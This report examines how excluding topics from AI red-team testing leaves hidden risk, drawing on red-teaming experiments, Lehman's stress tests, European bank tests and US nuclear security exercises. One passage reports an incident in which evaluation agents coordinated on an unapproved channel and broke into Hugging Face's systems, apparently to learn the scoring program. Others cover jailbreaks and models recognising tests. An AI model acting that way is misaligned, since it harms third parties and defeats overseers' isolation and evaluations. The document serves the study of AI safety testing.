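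Outside scrutiny is the main reason to think that sensitive topics might hide fewer failures. Academics and journalists like contested subjects, and anyone with an account can compare a chatbot's answers about two political parties. If they report what they find and the developer fixes it, p falls without any internal test. But the fix usually comes after users have encountered the failure, and outsiders can test only the systems they can access. They can't check whether a company's private agent would delete records for its chief executive. Outside scrutiny therefore compensates least for the tests that leaders have most reason to exclude.

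### Failures with a common cause

The independence assumption tends to overstate how many failures a team will miss because of an exclusion, since many failures come from a general weakness that shows up across topics. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, point out that a flaw in one product can expose many others when attackers exploit it through a general technique, such as a jailbreak that works on almost any request. A team that finds such a jailbreak while testing for fraud has also found a weakness that affects the topics it was told to avoid.

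In the case with riskier sensitive categories, suppose half of the failures in each sensitive category would also show up in an ordinary one, where the team finds them with the usual probability of 0.8. A clean report on the ordinary categories then works like a weak test of the sensitive ones, with a detection rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The probability of a failure in each sensitive category falls from 20% to 13%, and the residual risk after a restricted review is 30.5% instead of 41.1%. A full review also benefits, with its residual risk falling to 13.3%. The restricted review now achieves 61% of the full review's reduction in risk.

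How reassuring this is depends on the kind of failure. A broken filter probably affects many topics at once, but political bias or an agent's loyalty to its developer's executives may come from particular training data or instructions, and fraud tests would reveal little about either.

Testers can also share a blind spot across categories, which makes even a full review weaker than the calculation implies. According to Wang and colleagues, models trained to resist single-message attacks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation. A team that sends only single messages could miss this weakness in all ten categories, and ten clean results would then justify little more confidence than one.

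### The reader who does not know about the exclusion

Concealing an exclusion in the report causes separate harm. In the first case, a board that believes the review was complete will put the residual risk at 16.6%, when the correct figure is 41.1%. If the board releases products with a residual risk below 20%, it will approve one that it would have held back had it known about the exclusion.

Excluding tests reduces protection by the same amount whether or not the board is told. But a board that knows about the gap can hire an external evaluator, limit the release or delay it, and it can't respond in these ways if the gap is concealed. Disclosure matters even when there is an excellent reason for skipping a test, because the reason does not lower the risk in the skipped category.

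Hiding exclusions also makes honest reports less credible. With these numbers, a full review comes back clean 51% of the time and a restricted one 72% of the time, because a team that looks in fewer places has fewer chances to find anything. A clean report is therefore slight evidence of a restricted mandate. A reader who initially thinks a hidden exclusion is as likely as not should raise that probability to about 59% after a clean report and estimate the residual risk at 31%. An organisation that tested everything gets only partial credit for its work unless it can prove what it covered.

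### Experiments on what AI red teams find

No published study appears to have assigned AI red teams full or restricted mandates and compared the failures they found. The available experiments vary the testers' instructions instead, and show that these change where testers look and how often attacks succeed. Those results are much more relevant to d than to p.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from Google DeepMind. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 adversarial conversations with one of the company's models. Software generated each tester's instructions by combining up to five elements, including the rule to break, how aggressively to attack and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which demographic group to target. The researchers compared samples of these conversations with samples from two earlier exercises with more open instructions, one run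 by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. They sorted all the conversations into 20 themes.

The instructions steered the testers. The gender and race bias theme contained 1,013 conversations from *STAR*, 140 from Anthropic's exercise and 45 from DEF CON. The account passwords and security theme contained 476 from DEF CON and 10 from *STAR*. Open instructions did not produce broader coverage, because testers who received them concentrated on other themes, such as malicious requests and personal data. *STAR* claims in its abstract that its method improved coverage, but calls the coverage "similar" in the caption to its map of the conversations. The comparison relied on older datasets, so other differences between the exercises may also have contributed to the results.

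The same comparison included real conversations that users had flagged for undesired behaviour. Two themes (advice and recommendations; image analysis and software) made up 44% of these but less than 1% of the conversations in the three red-team exercises combined. The gap arose partly because the *STAR* testers could not upload files, and a flagged answer may be merely annoying. Still, the most common complaints concerned uncontroversial subjects. This is weak evidence against the assumption that failures concentrate in sensitive topics, and it shows that a team can leave large areas untested even when nobody has restricted it.

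Detection also depended on who judged the answers. For hate speech, annotators from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators. For stereotypes, the difference was small and could have been chance. A team can therefore provoke a failure and still record a pass, depending on who judges the answer.

The 2026 simulations by Feffer and colleagues come closer to a controlled experiment because they varied only the attacker's instructions. The researchers took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and rewrote them into 45 versions. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

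Naming a specific danger sometimes made the attacker less effective. Against GLM-5.2, the largest openly available model in the main experiment, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only 5.3% when they asked for a way to make the poison ricin. The researchers attribute this to the specific request triggering the model's safeguards, while broader requests avoided them.

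These success rates can be roughly converted into detection rates if each attack is independent. With ten attempts, an attacker who succeeds 13.9% of the time has a 78% chance of at least one success, and one who succeeds 5.3% of the time has a 42% chance. With a hundred attempts, both chances exceed 99%, so wording matters most when testers have little time. Assuming independence is optimistic, since attacks written from the same instructions tend to resemble one another.

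Success rates also varied with other features of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they did not. Both features were tied to particular source texts, so something else in those texts may explain the differences. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker, although it succeeded more often overall. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports a related effect, in which an automated attacker that adopted different personas succeeded more often than the baseline methods while keeping its prompts varied.

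*Comparison requires valid measurement* questions when attack success rates can measure safety. A higher rate may mean that the attacker found one weakness and used it repeatedly. The number of distinct serious failures matters more for evaluating a mandate, and none of these experiments compares that number between a full and a restricted topic list.

Limited topic lists are nevertheless normal. In the appendix to their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues class 21 human exercises as aimed at specific categories of harm and five as open-ended. Most of the 21 were probably focused for good reasons. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports the criticism that in-house teams favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users might name. This criticism applies to topic lists written by a developer. The paper describes three large public exercises intended to help correct the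 problem, but gives no count of failures that in-house teams had missed.

Researchers could test this directly by planting known failures in copies of a model, some in ordinary categories and some in sensitive ones, and randomly assigning teams a full or restricted mandate with the same amount of time. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team already builds models with planted flaws. The experiment would measure d and how often testers stumble on an excluded failure while working on something else. It could not measure p, because the researchers would have decided where to put the failures. Better evidence for p comes from what happened after real exclusions, such as the difficult scenarios that banks and nuclear plants left out of their security tests.

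## Bank and nuclear security tests that left out difficult scenarios

Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, ran monthly tests of its resistance to a financial shock until it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. That June, its staff calculated that most of its potential losses were in investments that the regular tests had excluded for years. European banking supervisors and the US nuclear regulator also left difficult scenarios out of official tests. In each case, the official result can be compared with later events or with what critics found.

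### Lehman's stress tests

After the collapse, a bankruptcy court had an examiner, the lawyer Anton Valukas, investigate why the bank had failed. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) drew on about 34 million pages of documents and more than 250 interviews.

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose if markets moved sharply against it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised Lehman Brothers, required the bank to run these tests regularly. Lehman's risk managers used 13 or 14 scenarios. Some recreated real events, such as the 1987 stock market crash, and others were hypothetical. The risk managers wanted to estimate the bank's losses in the kind of crisis that happens about once in ten years.

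When Lehman introduced the tests in about 2005, they covered stocks, bonds and other assets it could readily sell. They left out commercial property and private equity (stakes in companies not listed on a stock exchange). Lehman's staff reasoned that they could learn little about rarely traded assets from a scenario lasting a couple of weeks. The bank owned few of these assets at the time, and Valukas accepted that the results were still useful without them. The SEC knew about the exclusion.

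Lehman had mostly arranged loans and property deals to sell them on, which some of its officers called the "moving" business. In 2006 and 2007 it went into "storage", buying such assets with its own money and keeping them, but it did not change its tests. Risk managers several times discussed adding the new investments to the tests, and internal auditors advised the bank in a draft report of February 2007 to address its main risks, including assets it might be unable to sell. Lehman took no significant steps to do so until 2008, and in the meantime it made a series of very large property deals.

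Until late 2007, the tests also omitted Lehman's promises to lend to heavily indebted companies. This was apparently a mistake. Valukas's account of the exclusions contains no order from an executive to hide losses. A sensible technical decision had become outdated, and nobody with enough authority insisted on revising it.

In June 2008 Lehman's staff finally ran experimental tests that included the missing investments. One showed a maximum loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from property and private equity and only $2 billion from the trading positions that the regular tests covered. Another showed a loss of $13.4 billion, with $10.9 billion from previously excluded positions. Even if accurate, the regular tests would therefore have captured about a fifth of the loss in each case. The exact share depends on the assumptions, and for one set of results Lehman assumed that its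 private equity positions would lose half their value. But even if the losses on the excluded investments had been half as large, they would have made up about two-thirds of the total.

In the previous section's formula for residual risk, an excluded category keeps its original level of risk. At Lehman that risk grew, because the bank kept buying assets in the excluded category.

Lehman described its stress tests to outsiders as regular and comprehensive, and its executives did not tell the board about the tests' limits. In interviews, the directors generally told Valukas that they would have liked more information about significant, lasting problems with risk management, but would not necessarily have acted on it.

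Valukas (2010) later told Congress that the tests were "at best" meaningless because they left out investments such as commercial property. The tests did measure the risk in Lehman's trading positions, so "meaningless" is too harsh a description of the calculations, but it fairly describes their value to someone who wanted to know whether the whole bank could survive.

### Whether a complete test would have saved Lehman

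The exclusion explains why the stress tests missed most of the potential loss. It is much less clear that a complete test would have changed what the bank did, because Lehman's managers regularly overruled the warnings they received. They exceeded the bank's limit on commercial property by 70% and its limit on loans to indebted companies by 100%. Between December 2006 and December 2007 they raised the bank's overall risk limit from $2.3 billion to $4 billion. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, had argued for a smaller increase at the start of that period.

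In 2007 Lehman committed itself to a $2.3 billion stake in Archstone, a company that owned apartment buildings, but left the stake out of its daily risk calculation from May to August. Including it from the start would have shown that the bank was over its risk limit. When Lehman ended this exclusion, the excess became visible and lasted for several more months. The bank then raised the limit again.

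The experimental stress tests had even less effect. Lehman's staff ran them after the firm had already bought the investments, and nobody shared the results with senior management. Widening the scope of the tests would not have solved the separate problem that management ignored bad news.

Valukas found no good grounds for suing Lehman's officers or directors over their handling of risk. Delaware law, which applied to the company, protects business decisions unless they are reckless or irrational. Neither the limits nor the tests were legally binding on management. His finding concerns legal liability, so it is not evidence that the tests were adequate.

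### Two answers about Lehman's cash

Lehman also tested its liquidity, meaning its ability to keep paying its debts if lenders withdrew. Its own staff and an outside institution both studied this risk and reached opposite conclusions.

The investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008 when its lenders withdrew their funding. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which was preparing to lend to investment banks, then designed two scenarios based on that episode. Lehman, a rival of Bear Stearns, failed both, and would have needed another $84 billion to survive the full version and $15 billion to survive a milder one. The New York Fed tested the bank again in June with revised assumptions, and Lehman was again $15 billion short. In July Lehman presented its own test, which used similar assumptions, and passed with $13.1 billion to spare.

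The two results differed by about $28 billion. A liquidity test depends on guesses about how quickly different lenders will withdraw. The New York Fed's *Liquidity Stress Analysis* assumed that lenders would renew none of a bank's unsecured borrowing and would stop lending against all of its hardest-to-sell bonds and half of its moderately hard-to-sell ones. Small changes in such percentages can change the result by billions of dollars when a bank borrows on Lehman's scale.

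The result also depends on what counts as cash at the start. In June Lehman had placed $2 billion with Citigroup, which handled some of its payments, to reassure the bank, and Lehman kept counting the money as available. It also began counting securities it had pledged to JPMorgan. By 10 July the two totaled about $7.5 billion. Even if Lehman's test included the full $7.5 billion, that would explain only about a quarter of the gap.

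In August Lehman Brothers (2008) reworked an earlier scenario to compare its May and June positions on the same assumptions. It reported an improvement of $19 billion and attributed much of this to a larger starting pool of liquid assets. On 12 September, its last working day before the bankruptcy, it reported a pool of $32.5 billion, of which it could readily turn only about $2.4 billion into cash.

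Liquidity was fully in scope at Lehman, but the bank still passed a test it should have failed. Staff who choose a test's assumptions can get a reassuring result on a dangerous subject without excluding that subject or being dishonest. The New York Fed's tests were a better warning, but apparently no agency required Lehman to act on the results.

### The European bank tests of 2010 and 2011

In 2010 investors began to doubt that Greece and some other euro countries could repay their debts. Many European banks owned large amounts of those countries' bonds. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors, a group of national authorities, tested whether 91 banks had enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose money.

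The supervisors treated government bonds differently depending on where a bank kept them. Banks hold some bonds in a trading book, ready for sale, and value them at the market price. They keep others in a banking book until the borrower repays, and ordinarily record a loss only if repayment becomes doubtful. The supervisors reduced the value of bonds in the trading books. Because they assumed that no European government would default, they did not apply that reduction to the banking books, where the banks held most of their government debt.

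The supervisors made this assumption because European governments had agreed in May 2010 to create a rescue fund that could lend to countries in difficulty. The test covered only 2010 and 2011, and officials thought a default in that period was practically impossible with the fund in place. This forecast was nearly right, since Greece did not exchange its old bonds for less valuable ones until March 2012. But people run stress tests to learn about unlikely events, and investors deciding whether to lend to a bank for five years had to look beyond 2011.

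A default scenario would also have been politically awkward. Governments had just promised to prevent a default, and officially calculating its effects could have looked like doubting that promise. The test would have been controversial under this report's definition. It is unclear from the supervisors' stated reason whether this influenced them.

In July 2010 European regulators announced that seven banks had failed their stress test and needed €3.5 billion between them. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland asked for an international rescue, and the agreed package was €85 billion, including up to €35 billion for its banks. In March 2011 the Central Bank of Ireland published the results of a tougher test of four banks, which drew on BlackRock's examination of their loans. It concluded that the four banks needed another €24 billion.

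The missing default scenario was probably not the main reason the 2010 tests missed the problems that led to the Irish rescue, although commentators often mention the two together. Irish banks had lent recklessly against property, and their depositors and other lenders were withdrawing their money. The trouble then spread from the banks to the state, because the cost of supporting the banks helped to ruin the government's credit. The 2010 tests covered property loans, but the supervisors used assumptions that proved too mild, which is an example of the low detection rate described in the previous section. The supervisors also left out Anglo Irish Bank, one of the country's worst lenders.

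The European Banking Authority, which replaced the committee in 2011, made the next test stricter. It told banks to set money aside for government bonds in their banking books according to each country's credit rating. The scenario still did not include a government default. On 15 July 2011 the authority announced that eight of 90 banks had failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Six days later euro-area leaders agreed that private owners of Greek bonds would have to accept losses.

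Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, had passed the stress test easily. Its main capital ratio (capital as a share of risk-adjusted assets) stayed at about 10% in the adverse scenario, twice the pass mark. By October it needed a rescue, in which Belgium bought its Belgian banking business for €4 billion and three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing.

Dexia owned many long-term assets, including government bonds, and relied on short-term borrowing to pay for them. Worry about the bonds helped drive its lenders away, so the absence of a default scenario mattered more here than it had in Ireland. But the bank collapsed because it lost its funding. The 2011 test accounted for higher borrowing costs but did not examine whether a bank would still be able to borrow. A harsher assumption about Greece would have lowered Dexia's capital ratio, but the bank might still have passed.

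In July 2011 the European Banking Authority estimated that Europe's banks needed €2.5 billion in additional capital. In December its estimate was €114.7 billion. It had revalued government bonds at market prices in both the trading and banking books, but it had also raised the required capital ratio from 5% to 9%. The difference between the two estimates therefore greatly exaggerates the effect of what the July test left out.

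European supervisors were more open than Lehman about what they had left out. They published the assumption, and most of the banks disclosed how much debt they held from each government. The exclusion limited what the official result meant, but an analyst who thought a Greek default likely could partly make up for it by applying a different loss to those holdings and working out which banks would be in trouble.

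### The attacker that US nuclear plants must withstand

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, requires their owners to protect them against a specified kind of attack. Its description of the attackers, called the design basis threat, covers their number, training, weapons and tactics. The details are secret because they would help someone plan a real attack.

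The NRC stages mock attacks to test the guards. A professional team tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radioactive material, usually in three exercises over three days. The team may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. If a weapon is removed from the design basis threat, the plant's owner no longer has to pay for a defence against it, and the mock attackers can no longer find out what would happen if someone used it.

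The NRC revised the description in April 2003, in response to the terrorist attacks of September 2001. The new version assumed a considerably more dangerous attack, with more people and a larger vehicle bomb. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reviewed the revision process. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes the process as generally logical and well defined, but criticizes changes that the NRC made between the first draft and the final version.

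NRC specialists wrote the draft using intelligence about what terrorists had done elsewhere. In January 2003 they sent it to the industry, other federal agencies and state governments for comment. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to several weapons in the draft. It argued that one would make the bullet-resistant shielding at existing plants obsolete, and that defending against another would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. It also cited a 1967 rule, written with a possible Cuban attack on Florida in mind, that plants need not defend themselves against an "enemy of the United States".

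The same specialists received these comments while they were still analysing the intelligence. They then removed some of the weapons the industry had objected to and reduced the vehicle bomb to the size the industry had proposed. The commissioners who head the agency made further changes to the specialists' final recommendations.

| Part of the description | Staff recommendation after industry comments | Commissioners' decision |
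|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Raised to within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Larger than before, but smaller than in the January draft | Accepted |
| Weapons | Longer list than before, without several in the draft | Two more weapons removed |
| Weight each attacker carries | Based on how far attackers would rely on speed | Reduced |
| Employee who actively helps the attackers | Included despite industry objections | Included, but plants may reduce the likelihood by screening staff |

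NRC officials denied that industry pressure had decided the outcome. They told GAO that staff had changed their recommendations after further analysing the intelligence and which defences were reasonable. For example, terrorists had rarely used some of the weapons in armed assaults. The officials said staff had consulted the industry and analysed the threat at the same time only because the work was urgent, and that in future they would initially keep the two steps separate.

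GAO concluded that the process had created the appearance that the NRC made changes to suit what the industry considered reasonable and feasible, but it did not claim to have proved this. The sequence of draft, objection and removal fits both explanations. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* went further, describing the findings as evidence of "inappropriate influence". Brian spoke for the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group that had been warning about plant security for three years.

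The evidence about the commissioners is stronger, because they overruled their own experts. Staff had reported that one of the two weapons had been found in caches inside the United States, and that the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The document summarising the commission's changes gave no reason for removing the weapons. In written comments on their votes, one commissioner classed them as weapons of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their use was becoming more likely but wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A third wanted to keep both, and told GAO that he thought defence against one was affordable.

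GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what private guards can reasonably do, but objected that they had no explicit criteria for deciding what that is. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion and that the voting records already explained the decisions. The agency neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendations. The Department of Energy writes a similar description for its own sites where sabotage could release radiation, and it included several weapons that the NRC's did not.

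No terrorist group has attacked a US nuclear plant with the omitted weapons, so no outcome can show whether leaving them out was a mistake. The mock attacks cannot show it either, because they tested plants only against the permitted attacker. The NRC told GAO that plants had generally performed well in them, but this was an early assessment. The NRC had tested 20 of the 65 sites by November 2005 and, by GAO's count, 27 by the end of March 2006. Even with the permitted weapons, GAO's observers saw one site whose ability to defend itself was "at best questionable". At another exercise, guards may have learned something about the plan in advance.

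The commissioners had a defensible reason to limit what owners must pay for, but that reason did not require limiting what testers could try. They partly recognised this, and by early 2006 they had approved an option for mock attackers to exceed the official description at plants that had clearly succeeded in the first two exercises. Owners could decline, and those who expected a bad result had a strong incentive to do so.

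In 2005, Congress also passed a law requiring the NRC to consider 12 factors when it next revised the description, including large explosive devices and modern weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The law let the commissioners decide whether to include those weapons. The changes the NRC then proposed included attacks by boat and a vehicle bomb combined with another assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

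### Hindsight and selection

These cases are well known because something went wrong or because a congressional committee was worried. A healthy bank's stress tests don't get the kind of 34-million-page review that followed Lehman's collapse. Lehman excluded the same kinds of investment from its tests in 2005, when it was still healthy, and came to no harm. Most of the 84 European banks that passed in 2010 did not collapse either, although the supervisors had not tested any of them against a government default.

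The cases therefore cannot show how often an exclusion hides a serious failure. Estimating that would require a list of exclusions compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, including the many unremarkable ones, because counting only disasters would make almost any exclusion look reckless. No such list appears to exist for bank stress tests or mock attacks.

Knowing the outcome also makes the missing scenario look more obvious than it was. Warnings made at the time partly correct for this bias. Lehman's auditors raised the problem of unsellable assets more than a year before the bankruptcy, and the NRC's specialists gave their reasons for including the two weapons before the commissioners voted. But risk managers and security analysts warn of many things that never happen, and investigators tend to quote the warnings that came true.

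Serious attacks on nuclear plants are so rare that a badly defended site could go decades without one. Leaving difficult scenarios out of its security tests would then seem harmless, even though the lack of attacks would be very weak evidence that its defences worked.

Lehman's experimental stress tests avoid much of this difficulty. The bank's staff ran them in June 2008, before anyone knew it would fail, and the results would show the same concentration of risk in the excluded investments even if Lehman had survived. But they come from only one bank, which was studied because it collapsed.

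## Deciding which exclusions are justified

Lehman's exclusions had a defensible technical reason at first, but they eventually hid most of the bank's potential losses. Even when a test would do real harm, there may be another way to examine the same risk.

Harm caused by running a test is different from trouble caused by its result. A tester who asks an image generator for child abuse material may create an illegal image. Testing a hiring tool for age discrimination hurts nobody, although the company may face a lawsuit if the test shows that the tool rejects older applicants. The tool would be just as unfair untested, so the lawsuit is no reason to exclude the test.

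### Tests that would break the law

UK law treats a realistic AI-generated indecent image of a child much like a photograph. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* traces this to 1994, when Parliament extended an earlier law to "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs however they were made. Making or possessing one is a crime, so a tester who gets a model to produce one may be committing an offence, even if the test is meant to help prevent such images. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that the law blocked developers from running these tests or exposed them to significant legal risk. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

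The strongest reason to exclude a test is that staff would have to commit a serious crime to run it, as they would if they generated sexualised images of children. The images can also do harm if they resemble a real child or leak. But this exclusion can hide one of the worst failures a product can have. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was answering users' requests for sexualised images of children and posting the results on X, according to *Riana Pfefferkorn*, Stanford HAI's page about a policy fellow who studies these laws. The public found this failure in the live product, whatever xAI had tested beforehand.

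The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* could remove a legal barrier to testing in the UK. Since 29 June 2026, ministers have been able to make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. The protection can cover child abuse images, extreme pornography and sexual images of adults made without their consent. It can also cover written guides to abusing children, so it is relevant to chatbots as well as image generators. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, withdraw the authorisation, and make it a crime punishable by a fine for a tester to break the conditions. They can also authorise civil servants to do the testing.

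A tester gains protection under the Act only after Parliament approves the regulations and ministers authorise that tester. No regulations appear to have followed by October 2026, so UK developers still had no scheme to join. The Act also creates an offence of making or possessing an AI model adapted to produce child abuse images, but the offence had not taken effect by August. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the offence targets people who customise models for abuse, and that the testing power could let suitable organisations possess such models to study them.

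Testers in the United States have even less legal protection. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reported that federal law gave no protection to companies or researchers who test models for this material. Arkansas had exempted adversarial testing from its own law, but a state exemption does not bind federal prosecutors. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) examines the constitutional limits on prosecuting people for computer-generated images. In 2002, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images that were not obscene and involved no real child. Testers can hardly rely on that ruling, because they cannot know before the model responds whether the image will be obscene or resemble a real child.

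Congress does not appear to have changed this by October 2026. Two related Senate proposals would protect companies, but neither sets up a scheme for people who test models. One would protect companies that follow new guidelines for removing abuse images from training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. The other, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces from the Senate record of 20 May, would limit the liability of companies that store such material for the police.

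Pfefferkorn told Mithani that a narrow federal law would help most. The Department of Justice could also publicly promise not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith security research, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. Criminals might pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would solve most of the problem but leave out independent researchers. She has also heard the objection in Congress that legal protection would help big technology companies when they deserve punishment. It would, but it would also help the children whose images a safer model would refuse to make.

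Until the law changes, developers can use substitutes. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* recommends testing related but lawful content, behaviour and scenarios. A developer could, for instance, disconnect the image generator and send forbidden requests only to the filter that screens them, so that no image can result. It could also check whether a model can produce ordinary pictures of children and, separately, pictures of nude adults. Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, thinks a model with both abilities can combine them.

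A reassuring result from such a test is weaker evidence than one from a direct test. The computer scientist Elissa Redmiles told Mithani that in preliminary experiments her team removed about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. Thorn also relies on partners with authority to handle illegal images, so its engineers have to wait for them to report back before improving a model.

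Even a weak substitute test is useful. In the earlier calculation, a clean result from a test that catches only 40% of failures lowered the estimated risk for a sensitive category from 20% to 13%.

### Secret knowledge

Much of what would help someone build a nuclear weapon is classified in the United States, and the legal restrictions can apply even to people who work it out for themselves. Most staff at an AI company lack the clearance to know which of a model's answers are dangerous. If they did know, a good set of test questions with marked answers would help a weapons programme. A company therefore has sound reasons to keep its ordinary red team away from the subject. But if nobody else tests the model on it, the model might assemble scattered public facts into a useful design without anyone at the company recognising it.

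Anthropic solved this by having an outside agency do the testing. According to its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company ran no nuclear evaluations internally. Instead, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, tested the models and gave the company only high-level results and guidance. The two also developed a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that in early tests on artificial examples, the filter caught about 95% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones.

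This arrangement means the subject still gets tested, but it has drawbacks. Anthropic's engineers can't study the dangerous answers in detail, which makes repairs harder, and the public has to trust two organisations that publish almost none of their evidence. It also depends on the company and the government continuing to cooperate. The company's board still needs to know whether the test took place, which model the agency tested, and whether the result should delay a release.

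Governments are extending this approach to cyberattacks, where both sides hold secrets about weaknesses in real systems. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking leading developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release, as CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* reported. Agencies have up to 30 days to test them. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline.

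### Damage to people outside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers and had not agreed to take part in any test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

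On 23 July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill that would let the US government shut down or restrict risky AI models. After an incident like the OpenAI hack, a manager could reasonably propose that the company stop testing its models' ability to attack computers, because the test harmed a third party and a company that never ran one could not have caused this accident.

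But stopping the tests would not remove the ability from the models. Customers would receive agents that might break into other companies' systems while pursuing an ordinary goal, and the developer would have less warning. The accident showed that OpenAI's agents could coordinate despite its attempts to isolate them. A developer needs to know this before release, but OpenAI should have learned it in a safer setting.

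The remedy is to restrict the test environment and methods through the rules of engagement. Engineers can build a network with no route to the internet and fill it with imitation websites and invented data. They can block forbidden targets at the network level instead of relying on an instruction to the agent, and have people watch the run who can stop it. Before the agents start, another team can try to break out of the environment. It also makes sense to begin with a few agents and add more only when the controls have held.

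Testing on imitation systems will probably lower the detection rate, because they are less varied than the real internet and a model might recognise the test and behave differently. Some work may have to stop while engineers repair a faulty environment, as with Anthropic's pause on many internet-connected evaluations, described earlier. Such a pause is justified for as long as the repair takes, but if nobody sets a date to reconsider it, the company may come to treat a temporary gap as normal.

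### Distress to testers

Testers may spend weeks reading about torture, suicide or abuse, which could harm their mental health. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit in which moderators said that their work had damaged theirs. Unlike moderators, testers also have to invent the requests. Pendse and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that playing the part of someone who wants to do harm puts an additional strain on testers.

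An employer should limit testers' exposure to disturbing material, but excluding a subject from testing would leave users exposed instead, and they have no training or counselling and may be children. It is safer to have software write most of the attacks and sort the answers, with people examining a sample. Images can be shown small, blurred and in black and white. Testers can work short shifts, and managers can let them refuse a topic without damage to their careers.

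Software can't completely replace human reviewers, because people's judgement affects what counts as a failure. In Google DeepMind's *STAR* exercise, annotators from the group targeted by a hateful answer found more violations than other annotators. If the company had excused them all for their own protection, it would probably have counted fewer failures. It would be better to let them choose whether to take part, and to show them only the cases where their view is likely to matter.

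Hiring other testers is acceptable only if they have better protection. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* criticizes the industry for often giving this work to contractors in developing countries. If those contractors see the same material with less support, the company has merely moved the harm to people with less power to object.

### Political disputes

Governments restrict their own testers too. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests leading companies' models, the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on the most serious risks, such as models helping people develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and on crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

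A month later, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had changed its instructions to outside researchers who worked with the US AI Safety Institute. NIST had removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it sought, and asked researchers to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It had previously encouraged them to find and fix discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth. The change followed a January 2025 executive order in which President Trump called for AI systems free of ideological bias and "engineered social agendas".

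The British government moved away from the subject of bias, while the American government switched to a different idea of it. The renamed US institute later tested whether models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, repeated the Chinese Communist Party's views. Its staff could therefore test political content, but only the kinds the government cared about.

The British reason is the better one. An institute with access to secret information and a limited staff should probably spend its time on tests that others can't run, and outsiders can already check public chatbots for political bias. The government also announced the exclusion openly, so people can know that the institute's silence about bias doesn't mean it looked and found none.

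A blanket exclusion of "bias" tests is flawed because the word covers two very different problems. People may never agree on how a neutral chatbot would discuss taxation. They can agree much more easily that a hiring model should not give the same CV a lower score when the name at the top is a woman's, and discrimination law already sets a standard for such cases. The exclusion drops both tests because the first is hard to settle.

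Even a disputed property such as political bias can be tested without defining perfect neutrality. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a test that gives models matching requests from opposing political positions and compares the answers for quality and willingness to help. Anthropic published the method and the prompts so that critics could run or change the test. The test covers only single exchanges, mostly about American politics, and someone still had to choose the prompts. But a company can publish the differences between paired answers and let readers decide whether they matter.

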